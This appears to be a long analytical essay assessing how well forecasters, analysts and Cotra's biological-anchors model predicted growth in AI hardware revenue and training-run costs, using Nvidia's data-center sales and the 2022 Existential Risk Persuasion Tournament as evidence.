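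The recovery resolved some of this doubt. Data-center revenue rose by a third in the quarter to January 2020, to $968 million, several months before OpenAI announced GPT-3. By the quarter to October 2021, it had reached $2.9 billion, 4.6 times its level in the quarter to April 2019. The compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, by Lyzhov's count. Companies were buying far more AI hardware, including Mellanox's equipment, without using it for a much larger training run. A forecaster who correctly saw that the largest runs had plateaued would therefore have been badly wrong to conclude that investment in AI had leveled off.

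### How far the old trend goes

Between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2022, data-center revenue grew 3.62-fold in three years. The yearly growth factor is the cube root:

> (10.613 ÷ 2.932)^(1/3) = 1.535, or about 54 percent a year

This period is a reasonable choice because it includes both the pause and the recovery. At this growth rate, revenue would have reached $25 billion in fiscal 2024 and $38 billion in fiscal 2025. Actual revenue was about 1.9 and 3 times as high.

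The rise to fiscal 2025 was 10.9-fold. The old trend accounts for a factor of 3.6 and something new for a factor of 3.0, and the two multiply to give the total. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so they allow a fair division of the credit:

> share explained = years × ln(yearly growth factor) ÷ ln(actual revenue ÷ revenue in fiscal 2022)
>
> fiscal 2025: 3 × 0.429 ÷ 2.386 = 54 percent

The old trend therefore accounts for 54 percent of the rise measured in logarithms, which are suited to judging the growth rate. Dollars are more useful for judging how many data centers have to be built, and in dollars the trend accounts for only $28 billion of the roughly $105 billion increase, or 27 percent.

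Nvidia's acquisition of Mellanox inflates the earlier growth trend in its data-center revenue. Nvidia disclosed that Mellanox contributed 10 percent of the whole company's revenue in fiscal 2021, or about $1.67 billion. If all of that was data-center revenue, the rest of the data-center business took in $5.0 billion and grew by 69 percent, rather than 124 percent. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Closes Out Q4 & FY2021 With Another Round of Record Earnings* does the same subtraction and gets almost 70 percent.

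The commentary for fiscal 2022 gives no separate figure for Mellanox, so this estimate assumes that its sales continued at the fiscal 2021 pace. Nvidia owned Mellanox for only about nine months of fiscal 2021. A full year at that pace would bring in $2.2 billion, leaving $8.4 billion for everything else in fiscal 2022, which implies growth of 42 percent a year since fiscal 2019. If networking had instead grown to $3 billion, the rate would be about 37 percent. The table applies the 42 percent rate to all fiscal 2022 revenue, including Mellanox, because Mellanox customers would keep buying its equipment.

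| Fiscal year | Actual revenue | At 54% a year | Share explained | At 42% a year, without Mellanox's boost | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | $25 billion | 57% | $21 billion | 47% |
| 2025 | about $115 billion | $38 billion | 54% | $30 billion | 44% |
| 2026 | $193.7 billion | $59 billion | 59% | $43 billion | 48% |

The choice of years matters at least as much as Mellanox. Starting from fiscal 2017 gives growth of 66 percent a year, which would explain 64 percent of the rise to fiscal 2025. Starting from fiscal 2020, a flat year, gives 89 percent and would explain 80 percent of the rise, but only someone who already knew about the boom would choose to start at the bottom of a dip.

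At the end of 2021, Nvidia had not yet reported its results for fiscal 2022. The latest figures covered the twelve months to October 2021, when data-center revenue was $9.3 billion. It had grown 48 percent a year from $2.9 billion three years earlier. At that rate, it would reach $33 billion in the twelve months to January 2025.

Public sales figures thus supported a forecast that spending on AI hardware would triple or quadruple in three years, but gave no particular reason to expect tenfold growth. The extrapolation held for the first year, with fiscal 2023 revenue about 8 percent below the 54 percent trend. ChatGPT came out two months before the end of that year, and revenue departed from the trend afterwards.

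Growth in Nvidia's data-center revenue also limits how long the largest training runs can keep growing. The hardware used for GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million, or 7.5 percent of that revenue in fiscal 2022. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs themselves grew 2.4-fold a year. If the cost of their hardware kept growing at that rate and Nvidia's data-center revenue grew 54 percent a year, then after about six years the hardware for a single run would cost as much as a full year of that revenue. The largest runs could therefore have kept growing for several more years even without a boom in sales.

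### What analysts and Nvidia itself expected

Analysts were sometimes too optimistic about AI spending. In February 2018, when data-center sales had just doubled in a year, Romit Shah of the bank Nomura expected them to grow 64 percent that year, according to Fortune (2018). They grew 52 percent and were flat the year after, which gave people who followed Nvidia closely reason to doubt that rapid growth would continue.

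After the pause, analysts were too cautious instead. By February 2021, Nvidia had beaten expectations for eight quarters in a row, according to Futurum Group's *Record Breaking Quarter and Year Wraps Up NVIDIA Fiscal 2021*. But it beat them by small margins. In the latest quarter, investors had expected the whole company's revenue to grow by more than 55 percent, and it grew 61 percent. Companies also tend to guide analysts toward targets they can beat, so the streak is weaker evidence of excessive caution than it seems.

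Three months before GPT-3, Nvidia had publicly connected larger language models to sales of its chips, which it stood to gain from. On the February 2020 call, Kress told investors that models like BERT needed roughly ten times as much compute to train as earlier image models. She added that Microsoft had just used Nvidia's machines to train the largest language model yet announced, and was using BERT more than a million times a second.

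Even so, Nvidia did not present large language models as the main source of its future growth. In his letter for fiscal 2021, chief executive Jensen Huang described four waves of AI. The first two were a new kind of computing and AI services from internet companies. Next would come AI in factories, hospitals and shops, followed by self-driving cars and robots. Huang mentioned language mainly when describing a speech assistant, one of several products in the letter.

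Nvidia made enormous claims about the size of its market, but they were too vague to test. Nvidia (2022) told shareholders that more than 25,000 companies had adopted its products, in industries worth $100 trillion. That is about the size of the world economy, and investors couldn't work out from it how much would go to Nvidia. In March 2022 the company also told investors it had a long-term opportunity of $1 trillion a year, including $300 billion for chips and systems. This looked like salesmanship at the time, because data-center revenue was below $11 billion. Sales in the latest quarter amount to $430 billion a year. But Nvidia didn't say when it expected to reach $1 trillion, and that total included another $300 billion from cars, a business that brought in $2.3 billion in fiscal 2026.

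Nvidia's short-term forecasts are more revealing because the company had to be roughly right. In February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release, it expected total revenue of $6.5 billion for the quarter to April. Data-center sales had been slowing. Nvidia (2024) reported $18.4 billion for the quarter to January 2024, up 409 percent, which implies $3.6 billion a year earlier, only 11 percent more than in the quarter to January 2022.

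On May 24, 2023, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $11 billion for the quarter to July, roughly 50% more than the $7.2 billion or so that analysts had expected. Their estimate was that far off even though the quarter had already begun and ChatGPT had become a sensation six months earlier. Analysts' estimates were closer by February 2025, when Nvidia reported quarterly data-center revenue of $35.6 billion, compared with an expected $34.2 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

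The analysts' error in May 2023 is among the best evidence that the boom in total AI investment was a surprise. These analysts covered Nvidia, could talk to its customers, and had far more information than anyone had in 2021. Nvidia had given no hint of the jump three months earlier. An outsider in 2021 can hardly be blamed for failing to predict orders that Nvidia apparently did not see coming in early 2023.

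### What a share price can test

A share price helps check claims that everyone should have seen something coming. People who saw it coming could have profited by buying the shares, and their buying would have pushed the price up until the opportunity was gone. If the price stayed low, either few people with money saw it coming or they weren't confident enough to bet on it. Hindsight also can't change a past share price, as it can change what people say in interviews years later.

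Nvidia's shares lost about half their value in 2022. They then rose roughly ninefold over 2023 and 2024. Investors plainly did not price in the boom at the end of 2022, but it is harder to say how unlikely they thought it was. Suppose that the company was worth 1 without a boom and *V* with one, and that investors gave the boom a probability *p*. Then

> price before = (1 − p) × 1 + p × V
>
> rise once the boom is certain = V ÷ (1 − p + pV)

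A ninefold rise implies that investors had given the boom about a 1 percent chance if *V* is 10, or about a 6 percent chance if *V* is 20. The price alone isn't enough to separate the probability of a boom from its size, and real investors also changed their minds about competition and interest rates.

The 2022 fall in Nvidia's share price is even harder to interpret. Rising interest rates hurt most technology shares that year, because they make distant profits worth less today. Nvidia's gaming business was also collapsing, and its revenue in the quarter to January 2023 was 46 percent lower than a year earlier. Data-center revenue still grew by about 41 percent over the fiscal year, so anyone who judged AI spending by the halved share price would have got even the direction wrong. Something similar happened in November 2026, when Nvidia's shares fell 14 percent in their longest losing run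 since 2008 (Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*). The company had just announced that data-center revenue had more than doubled.

The share price has a more basic weakness as a defense of forecasts that the largest training runs would stop growing. GPT-4's hardware cost less than a tenth of what Nvidia sold to data centers in fiscal 2022, and its developers could also have used another company's chips. Investors could therefore fully expect training runs of that size without paying noticeably more for Nvidia's shares. The price supports treating the boom in total investment as a surprise, but it isn't an excuse for those forecasts.

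### Private funding and Meta's cluster

Stanford University's annual AI Index reported private investment in AI companies of about $94 billion for 2021, roughly twice the 2020 figure. The next edition reported about $92 billion for 2022, a 27 percent fall from its upwardly revised figure for 2021. The money went to many kinds of company, including developers of self-driving cars and medical software, so most of it had little to do with large language models.

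Private funding fell in 2022, while chip sales grew. Start-ups depend on investors' mood and on interest rates, whereas the biggest buyers of chips could pay from their own profits. The doubling of private funding in 2021 was a public sign of enthusiasm, but a forecaster who extended either year's trend would have missed the reversal that followed, first the fall and then the boom.

Large clusters were a more specific sign. Microsoft had announced its supercomputer for OpenAI in 2020, and in January 2022 Meta, as Facebook now called itself, announced a research cluster of its own. It already had about 6,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and was due to have 16,000 by the middle of the year, with a combined speed of nearly 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At a quarter of that speed,

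> GPT-3's compute: 3.1 × 10²³ ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 250,000 seconds, or about three days
>
> a full year: 1.25 × 10¹⁸ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A year on this machine would supply about 125 times GPT-3's compute, almost exactly the amount Lohn and Musser estimated that same month for a hypothetical GPT-4. Two years earlier Pesenti, then head of Meta's AI work, had ruled out nine-figure experiments as unaffordable. Meta intended the cluster for many projects, from speech recognition to detecting harmful posts, and had not promised a single giant training run. But by early 2022 a second large company was paying for hardware capable of such a run.

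## Cotra's 2020 spending forecast and the 2022 forecasting tournament

At least two forecasts of the dollar cost of the largest training run predate ChatGPT. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made one in 2020. Several dozen participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament answered much the same question, with access to nearly all the evidence Cotra had and two more years of it. Their typical forecast for the end of 2024 was less than a tenth of hers for 2025.

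### How Cotra reached a billion dollars

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Most of the work concerns how much compute this would take, which she judged by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. She also needed to know how much compute a developer could buy:

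> compute available = willingness to spend on one run × operations per dollar

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar quotes Cotra's passages on willingness to spend (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation). Cotra started from AlphaStar, which she believed was the most expensive published training run, at about $1 million. She guessed that companies had already completed unpublished runs costing $2 million to $8 million. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and at least $80 million by the end of 2021. She forecast $1 billion for 2025.

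Getting from $1 million to $1 billion takes ten doublings, or one every six months for five years. Cotra thought this pace was consistent with the recent growth in spending and with what companies like Google could afford. But her forecast rises fastest at the start. It more than doubles in five months, from $8 million in July 2020 to $20 million that December, but doubles only every 13 months between the end of 2021, when it reaches $80 million, and the end of 2025, when it reaches $1 billion.

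Cotra also addressed why a company would pay for such runs, which the cost-based forecasts left out. She judged that excitement about deep learning was already strong enough for several companies to fund runs costing a few hundred million dollars, based on "promising research results and/or very modest value-added". This was a judgment about executives, not supported by sales figures. Jones made a similar judgment the same month.

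Beyond 2025, she assumed that a company had already spent $1 billion on a run and had a transformative model in view. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon more than $50 billion each. Such companies were worth about ten times their cash and could perhaps borrow 10 to 50 percent of their market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion. Cotra concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one project by 2040. She expected a whole project to cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final run, so she put the final run at about $100 billion:

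> doubling time = 15 years ÷ log₂($100 billion ÷ $1 billion) = 15 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 2.3 years

Cotra called this about two years. (Hadshar's comparison uses 2.5.)

The last part of Cotra's forecast is a cap on spending for a single training run. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of one year's US GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo program about 3.6 percent over its four peak years. She supposed that a country might go somewhat further for transformative AI and spend 1 percent of GDP a year for five years. If the whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, that run can cost up to 1 percent of a year's GDP, which Epoch AI puts at $233 billion for the United States in 2021. With spending doubling every two years and GDP growing at 3 percent, the largest run would reach the cap in the early 2040s.

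Carey had used similar limits, based on company budgets and national megaprojects, to work out when growth would have to stop. Cotra assumed spending would eventually reach them and asked how long that would take.

Cotra's evidence was mostly public, but some of it may not have been. She names Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano as technical advisors, though she stresses that the conclusions are her own. Amodei knew what OpenAI hoped to build, so a reader with only the published papers might reasonably have been less confident than she was.

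### The retreat of August 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. But she now thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was "a little less likely", after a market downturn that had hit technology companies especially hard.

She was also surprised that companies had not commercialized language models more vigorously. She had expected products such as personal assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding assistants that excited people more than Codex did. She thought that either the models were less impressive than they had seemed, or turning a capable model into economic value was harder than she had believed.

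In a reply to a reader, Cotra wrote that AI was in a boom and that spending on large training runs was rising fast because it was still low enough to increase easily. She expected further increases to become hard only in the 2040s or 2050s, when runs would cost tens of billions of dollars.

The revision brought Cotra's forecast closer to the outcome, since no public estimate puts the cost of any 2025 training run at $1 billion. But the downturn was a poor reason for the revision. Training runs became far more expensive over the next three years, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the same month Cotra published her update.

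### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked through 172 questions in four stages. They discussed their forecasts in writing with their teams, and each team wrote a rationale summarizing its arguments. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and rationales that helped other people forecast more accurately. Forecasters could change their answers until October 31, a month before ChatGPT's release.

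In Question 46, forecasters predicted spending on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Each forecaster gave five estimates, ranging from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Only about 30 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered the questions relevant to Cotra's model, and about a third of those experts came from fields other than AI or general existential risk.

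The median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Hadshar calculated that their answers imply yearly spending growth between 2024 and 2050 of 6.4 to 11 percent for superforecasters and 5.7 to 19.5 percent for experts. The lower end of each range comes from the group's median 5th-percentile answers, and the upper end from its median 95th-percentile answers.

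Those growth rates are startlingly low. The superforecasters' median answers imply a doubling every 8.4 years, so

> $35 million × 2^(26 ÷ 8.4) ≈ $300 million in 2050

Grok 4's training run cost more than this sum in 2025. Cotra's cap for 2050 is more than a thousand times higher. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The slow growth in spending contributed more to this change than any other input.

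### What the teams wrote

The rationales are unusually good evidence because they record what people thought the public signals meant before anyone knew the outcome. One team described its main internal disagreement. The lower forecasts, including the team's median, were based on multiplying the cost of current projects by a modest factor. Forecasters with higher estimates followed Cotra in expecting spending to grow quickly toward levels set by company budgets, proven usefulness and national megaprojects.

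The multiplier method's forecast depends on the starting point and on whether costs are rising. One team wrote that training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years", with DeepMind's AlphaZero and Google's PaLM costing roughly the same. But outsiders' estimates for DeepMind's game-playing programs were very uncertain. PaLM had used eight times as much compute as GPT-3. At GPT-3's price per operation, it would have cost $37 million, more than the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024. If the price of compute had halved between the two models, PaLM would have cost about $18 million. Costs may well have been flat, but the evidence for that was weak.

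Another team cited both Lyzhov's plateau and Carey's ceiling. It noted that if OpenAI's trend had held, the largest training run in 2021 would have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. It added that, by Carey's calculation, the trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company could afford. But a ceiling so far above GPT-3's cost gave no reason to expect low spending in 2024.

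Several teams considered the economy. One wrote, "The days of 'easy money' may be over," citing cuts at Meta and Google. But by Jones's figures, a $35 million training run was less than 0.1% of what one of the largest companies spent each year on research and capital projects, so such a company could cut its budget severely and still pay for the run.

Chinchilla, DeepMind's model of March 2022, persuaded some forecasters that runs would stay small. One team argued that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would lack enough data to train well, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. By Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes

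> 6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 2 × 10¹² tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

where the 6 × 10¹¹ already includes the factor of six operations per parameter. That is about four times GPT-3's compute, or $18 million at GPT-3's price. The reasoning is therefore consistent with the low forecasts, but its premise about data failed. GPT-4 used about 34 times as much compute as Chinchilla, whatever its number of parameters. Another forecaster who expected text models to hit a wall was unsure why it would last, since developers could turn to video and other data.

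Other arguments for low spending were more speculative. Cheaper chips and better algorithms might reduce developers' costs. Running an experiment for more than a few months seemed unwise, which might limit how much each one cost. AI might become modular, so that total spending rose while each run stayed small. Some forecasters suspected that the recent spending had been "just researchers showing off".

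On the other side, one team pointed to strong competition between wealthy companies. Another wrote that companies were only starting to make money from AI and that more revenue would bring more spending. A third imagined an international project on the scale of a particle collider, or a contest between the United States and China. These teams identified forces that did raise spending, but they attached no numbers to them in their rationales. The team that mentioned revenue had a median forecast of only $25 million for 2024.

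None of the passages on spending that Hadshar quotes mentions Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, Nvidia's sales, or the finding by Sevilla and colleagues, published four months before the tournament began, that compute was doubling every six months. Some forecasters may have known about all three, but the forecasts also show signs of haste. On a related question about the price of computing, one team concluded that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and some answers for 2024 were worse than prices buyers could already get.

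### GPT-4 and the argument over hindsight

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months after the tournament opened, but did not announce it until March 2023. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the training run cost $40 million. Hadshar cites $60 million, the figure Epoch AI used for the largest run as of 2023. On either estimate, OpenAI had exceeded the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 while they were still debating the forecast.

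In an online discussion of the results, Daniel Kokotajlo said he was baffled that the forecasts could be so bad. By his reading of the data, the most aggressive forecast put the cost of the largest run at $70 million in 2025 and about $140 million in 2032. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing, before GPT-3 had shown what scale could do. The 2032 forecast was therefore about a quarter of the value of the computing that Microsoft alone had given OpenAI 13 years earlier.

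Another reader replied that people had made these forecasts in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, Microsoft's much larger investment and any serious information about GPT-4. The reader agreed that the forecasts were low but didn't consider them ridiculous.

In his objection, Kokotajlo misreads the figure labeled "most aggressive" in the published comparison. It is the median of the superforecasters' 95th-percentile answers, so about half of those who answered gave a 95th percentile of $70 million or more, and the highest individual answer may have been far higher. His figure for 2032 is also an interpolation that assumes spending grows at a constant rate from 2024 to 2050, but the forecasters could have expected fast growth first and slow growth later.

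He was also comparing one training run with several years of a laboratory's computing. By his own figures, OpenAI got about $500 million of computing. If a tenth of that went to final runs, as in 2024, those runs would have cost about $50 million in total, which is between the superforecasters' median for 2024, $35 million, and their median 95th percentile. Microsoft's investment was good evidence that somebody could soon afford a run costing tens of millions of dollars, which is consistent with the superforecasters' median.

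The objection is much stronger against the long-range forecasts. A forecast that the largest training run would still cost about $140 million in the early 2030s implies that no company would choose to spend much more on one for a decade, although several could have paid for it out of a few days' revenue. Forecasters could have seen this before ChatGPT or GPT-4 came out. The reply about hindsight is therefore an adequate defense of the 2024 figures but a weak defense of forecast growth of 6 to 20 percent a year.

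The tournament's rules counted unreleased models, so forecasters could also have allowed for secret runs without knowing about GPT-4. Cotra had reasoned that the largest run at any time was probably unpublished and two to eight times as expensive as the largest published one. Applying her range to the superforecasters' median gives $70 million to $280 million. Hadshar found no sign that the teams considered secret runs, and could not tell whether they disagreed with Cotra, overlooked the possibility or misunderstood the rules.

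### Scoring the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews 38 short-term questions from the tournament that had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's summary of that review gives no official answer to the spending question, so the comparison has to use outside estimates.

| Forecast | For | Predicted cost | Estimated cost of the largest known run | Predicted ÷ estimated |
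|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | end of 2020 | at least $20 million | $4.6 million (GPT-3) | at least 4.3 |
| Cotra | end of 2021 | at least $80 million | under $46 million | at least 1.7 |
| Cotra | 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million (Grok 4) | 2.0 |
| Tournament superforecasters | end of 2024 | $35 million | at least $40 million (GPT-4) | at most 0.9 |
| Tournament experts | end of 2024 | $60 million | at least $40 million (GPT-4) | at most 1.5 |

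The figure for 2021 is an upper limit, because no public run had reached ten times GPT-3's compute by then, and ten times GPT-3's cost is $46 million. Cotra's first two forecasts were therefore well above the cost of any publicly known run. Unpublished runs could in principle have matched them, but the first run known to have come near $80 million was GPT-4's, which cost half that and came eight months after her date.

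Cotra's main forecast for 2025 was more accurate. It was $1 billion, twice the estimate for Grok 4. Her forecast was in 2020 dollars, and US prices rose by about a quarter in the meantime, so adjusting for inflation widens the gap to a factor of about 2.5. The Grok 4 estimate falls between this forecast and her conservative one of $300 million. As of July 2026, no public estimate had reached $1 billion, so she was at least a year early.

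In compute, she came closer still, partly through luck. Her original model assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025:

> $1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed twice the spending and less than half the operations per dollar, so the two errors nearly cancelled. In 2022 she raised her estimate of operations per dollar to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, almost four times what the estimates for Grok 4 imply. Combined with her 2020 spending forecast, that figure would have made her forecast of total operations far too high.

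The tournament is harder to score fairly because GPT-4's cost is only a minimum for the record at the end of 2024. If the record had grown smoothly from $40 million in August 2022 to $490 million in July 2025, it would have been about $300 million at the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median would then have been too low by a factor of almost nine, and the experts' by a factor of five. But the record rises in jumps, and if it was still at or near GPT-4's cost at the end of 2024, the superforecasters were only slightly low and the experts somewhat high.

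A second test uses the superforecasters' answer on hardware prices, which Hadshar converts to 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. At that price, $35 million would buy 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, barely more than the 2 × 10²⁵ that GPT-4's training had used more than two years before.

All these scores depend on what counts as the cost of a training run. *Report on frontier model training* argues for counting the full purchase price of the hardware, plus a year or so of operating expenses, because a developer cannot train the model without committing that money. GPT-4's hardware cost an estimated $800 million. By this measure, spending reached Cotra's $1 billion about two years earlier than she forecast, and the tournament's medians were too low by a factor of 13 to 23 even if no one had trained a larger model. However, Cotra explicitly forecast the compute for a single final run, separately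 from the whole project. The lower cost estimates fit her definition better, and they also make the tournament's forecasts less inaccurate.

### The retrospectives of 2025 and 2026

John Crox's 2025 report card used Epoch AI's measurements to grade a later version of Cotra's model, built by the researcher Tom Davidson. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, applies most of the results to Cotra as well. He finds that both researchers were close on willingness to spend and the price of compute. They did not account for training runs getting longer, and they were far off on algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result.

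Cotra and Davidson expected methods to improve about 1.3-fold a year, against Epoch AI's estimate of threefold. Combining methods with compute, they expected a yearly gain of 3.6-fold, and Crox's figure for the actual gain is 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference:

> ln(3.0 ÷ 1.3) ÷ ln(10.7 ÷ 3.6) = 0.84 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 77 percent

The rest comes from compute. A gap of this size compounds to a factor of more than 200 over five years. Using Epoch AI's numbers in Davidson's model moves its forecast for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

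Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this halving time to between two and three and a half years, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with a clear score. Alexander argues that the opposite applied, because AlexNet's level had become an easy target with little left to gain, while the frontier still had much room for improvement.

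Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was too low, though it is less certain by how much. Estimates of catch-up algorithmic progress can be many times higher than Crox's. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* measures how quickly later models match an ability that earlier ones already had, and one of its checks gives an average of 44-fold a year. Epoch AI measures something different, but Cotra's figure is far too low by either measure.

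Cotra forecast the cost of one training run, whereas Alexander defines willingness to spend as the money that companies put into AI chips and data centers. He says that Cotra and Davidson "more or less predicted the giant data center buildout", but a developer's total spending can grow much faster than the cost of one run. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, compared with Cottier and colleagues' 2.4-fold for the cost of the largest runs. Cotra deserves credit for a good forecast of the largest run, but only indirect credit for the boom.

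Other critics of the retrospective object to grading the model's parts separately. They argue that Cotra's central question was when transformative AI would arrive, that her answer now looks decades too late, and that a sound estimate of one input can't make up for a method based on guesses about brains and evolution. This is a fair complaint about the model as a whole, but it doesn't apply to the spending forecast, which did not use the biological comparisons for the years up to 2025.

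### Would a simple trend line have done better?

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, on the 38 resolved questions. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the trend. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

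The forecasters mostly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that occurred on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave 24.6 percent. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their errors on AI.

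The institute says the simple rules succeeded because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The cost of the largest training run, however, was changing quickly. A prediction of no change from the "$10M figure" was already wrong by August 2022 and would have been badly wrong within months.

Extending the trend would have helped only if a forecaster chose the right trend. Epoch AI later measured past growth in training costs, using systems released up to July 2022. For all systems together, costs had grown about 3.1-fold a year. For the large-scale systems since late 2015, the figure was only 1.6-fold, with a 90 percent interval from 1.3 to 2.5. Starting from GPT-3's $4.6 million in mid-2020, these rates give very different results for the end of 2024:

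> large-scale systems: $4.6 million × 10^(0.2 × 4.5) ≈ $37 million
>
> all systems: $4.6 million × 10^(0.49 × 4.5) ≈ $740 million

Extrapolating the slower trend gives almost exactly the superforecasters' median of $35 million. A careful forecaster who extrapolated from the largest runs, which seemed the most relevant group, would therefore have done no better than the tournament for 2024. Costs actually grew about 2.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, at the top of the interval for large-scale systems.

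After 2024, however, the forecasters expected slower growth than any trend in that data shows. The low end of Epoch AI's interval for large-scale systems is growth of about 26 percent a year. At that rate, $35 million would become about $14 billion by 2050, more than 40 times the superforecasters' implied median.
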